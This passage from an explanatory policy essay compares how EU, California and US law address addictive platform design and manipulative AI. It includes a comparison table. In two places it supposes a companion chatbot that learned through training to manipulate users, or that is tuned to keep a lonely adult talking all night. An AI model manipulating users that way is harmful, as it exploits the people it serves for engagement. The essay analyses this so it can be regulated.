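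All three findings are preliminary, and the companies can reply before the Commission decides. The law also has a built-in weakness. It requires companies to assess and reduce their risks properly, so a company could commission thorough reports, add a few controls that hardly anyone uses, and argue that it had complied. The Commission seems aware of this, because it criticized results as well as paperwork when it objected that TikTok's "not interested" button may not be enough to change the feed.

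### The AI Act, California and the American courts

The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since February 2025. The ban covers subliminal techniques and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that seriously impair someone's ability to make an informed decision. It applies if a system is meant to distort people's behaviour or has that effect, and if it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. According to the law's preamble, the harm doesn't have to be intentional.

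Even so, the word "purposefully" makes the ban awkward to apply to a system that learned to manipulate through training. A separate ban on exploiting vulnerable people does not contain that word, but it covers only vulnerability due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, which might not include Sam's loneliness in a new city.

California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, mostly requires specific precautions. Companies must tell users they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a procedure for users who mention suicide. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue. These duties are easy to check, but they don't change the app's objective. Sam is an adult who knows his companion is software, so its developer could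 obey the law and still tune the app to keep him talking all night.

American plaintiffs have also sued social media companies for negligence. They target features such as endless scrolling because federal law largely protects platforms from liability for what users post. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who had used their apps since childhood. The verdict does not decide the many similar cases, but it shows that a jury can find an app's design to be a cause of harm. Negligence means a lack of reasonable care, so plaintiffs do not have to prove bad intent, although punitive damages in California require malice, oppression or fraud.

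| Rule | Is bad intent necessary? | What someone has to show | Position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digital Services Act | No | The platform did not properly assess or reduce a systemic risk | Three preliminary findings on addictive design |
| AI Act ban on manipulation | No intent to harm, but the technique must be manipulative or deceptive | Distorted behaviour, and significant harm that occurred or was likely | In force since February 2025 |
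| California's chatbot law | No | The company left out a required precaution | In force since January 2026 |
| American negligence law | Only for punitive damages | Careless design that injured the plaintiff | Jury verdict against Meta and YouTube in March 2026 |

### Harms without a wrongdoer

These rules partly answer the argument that measures against misuse overlook structural harm, because they apply even when a product works as designed and nobody meant to harm its users. But a rule based on effects needs evidence of effects, and the best evidence would come from long-running comparison groups that only the platforms can set up. A company might not want to run an experiment whose results could be used against it in court, so regulators could require the largest platforms to keep such groups and let independent researchers analyse them.

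The courts are also better suited to some harms than others. A woman who became ill after years on Instagram can sue, but when the newspaper in Ruth's city moved a reporter from covering the council to covering the courts, no resident had an injury to show a jury. The Digital Services Act could apply to that harm, since its list of systemic risks includes negative effects on civic discourse, but the Commission's three findings on addictive design all concern users' wellbeing.
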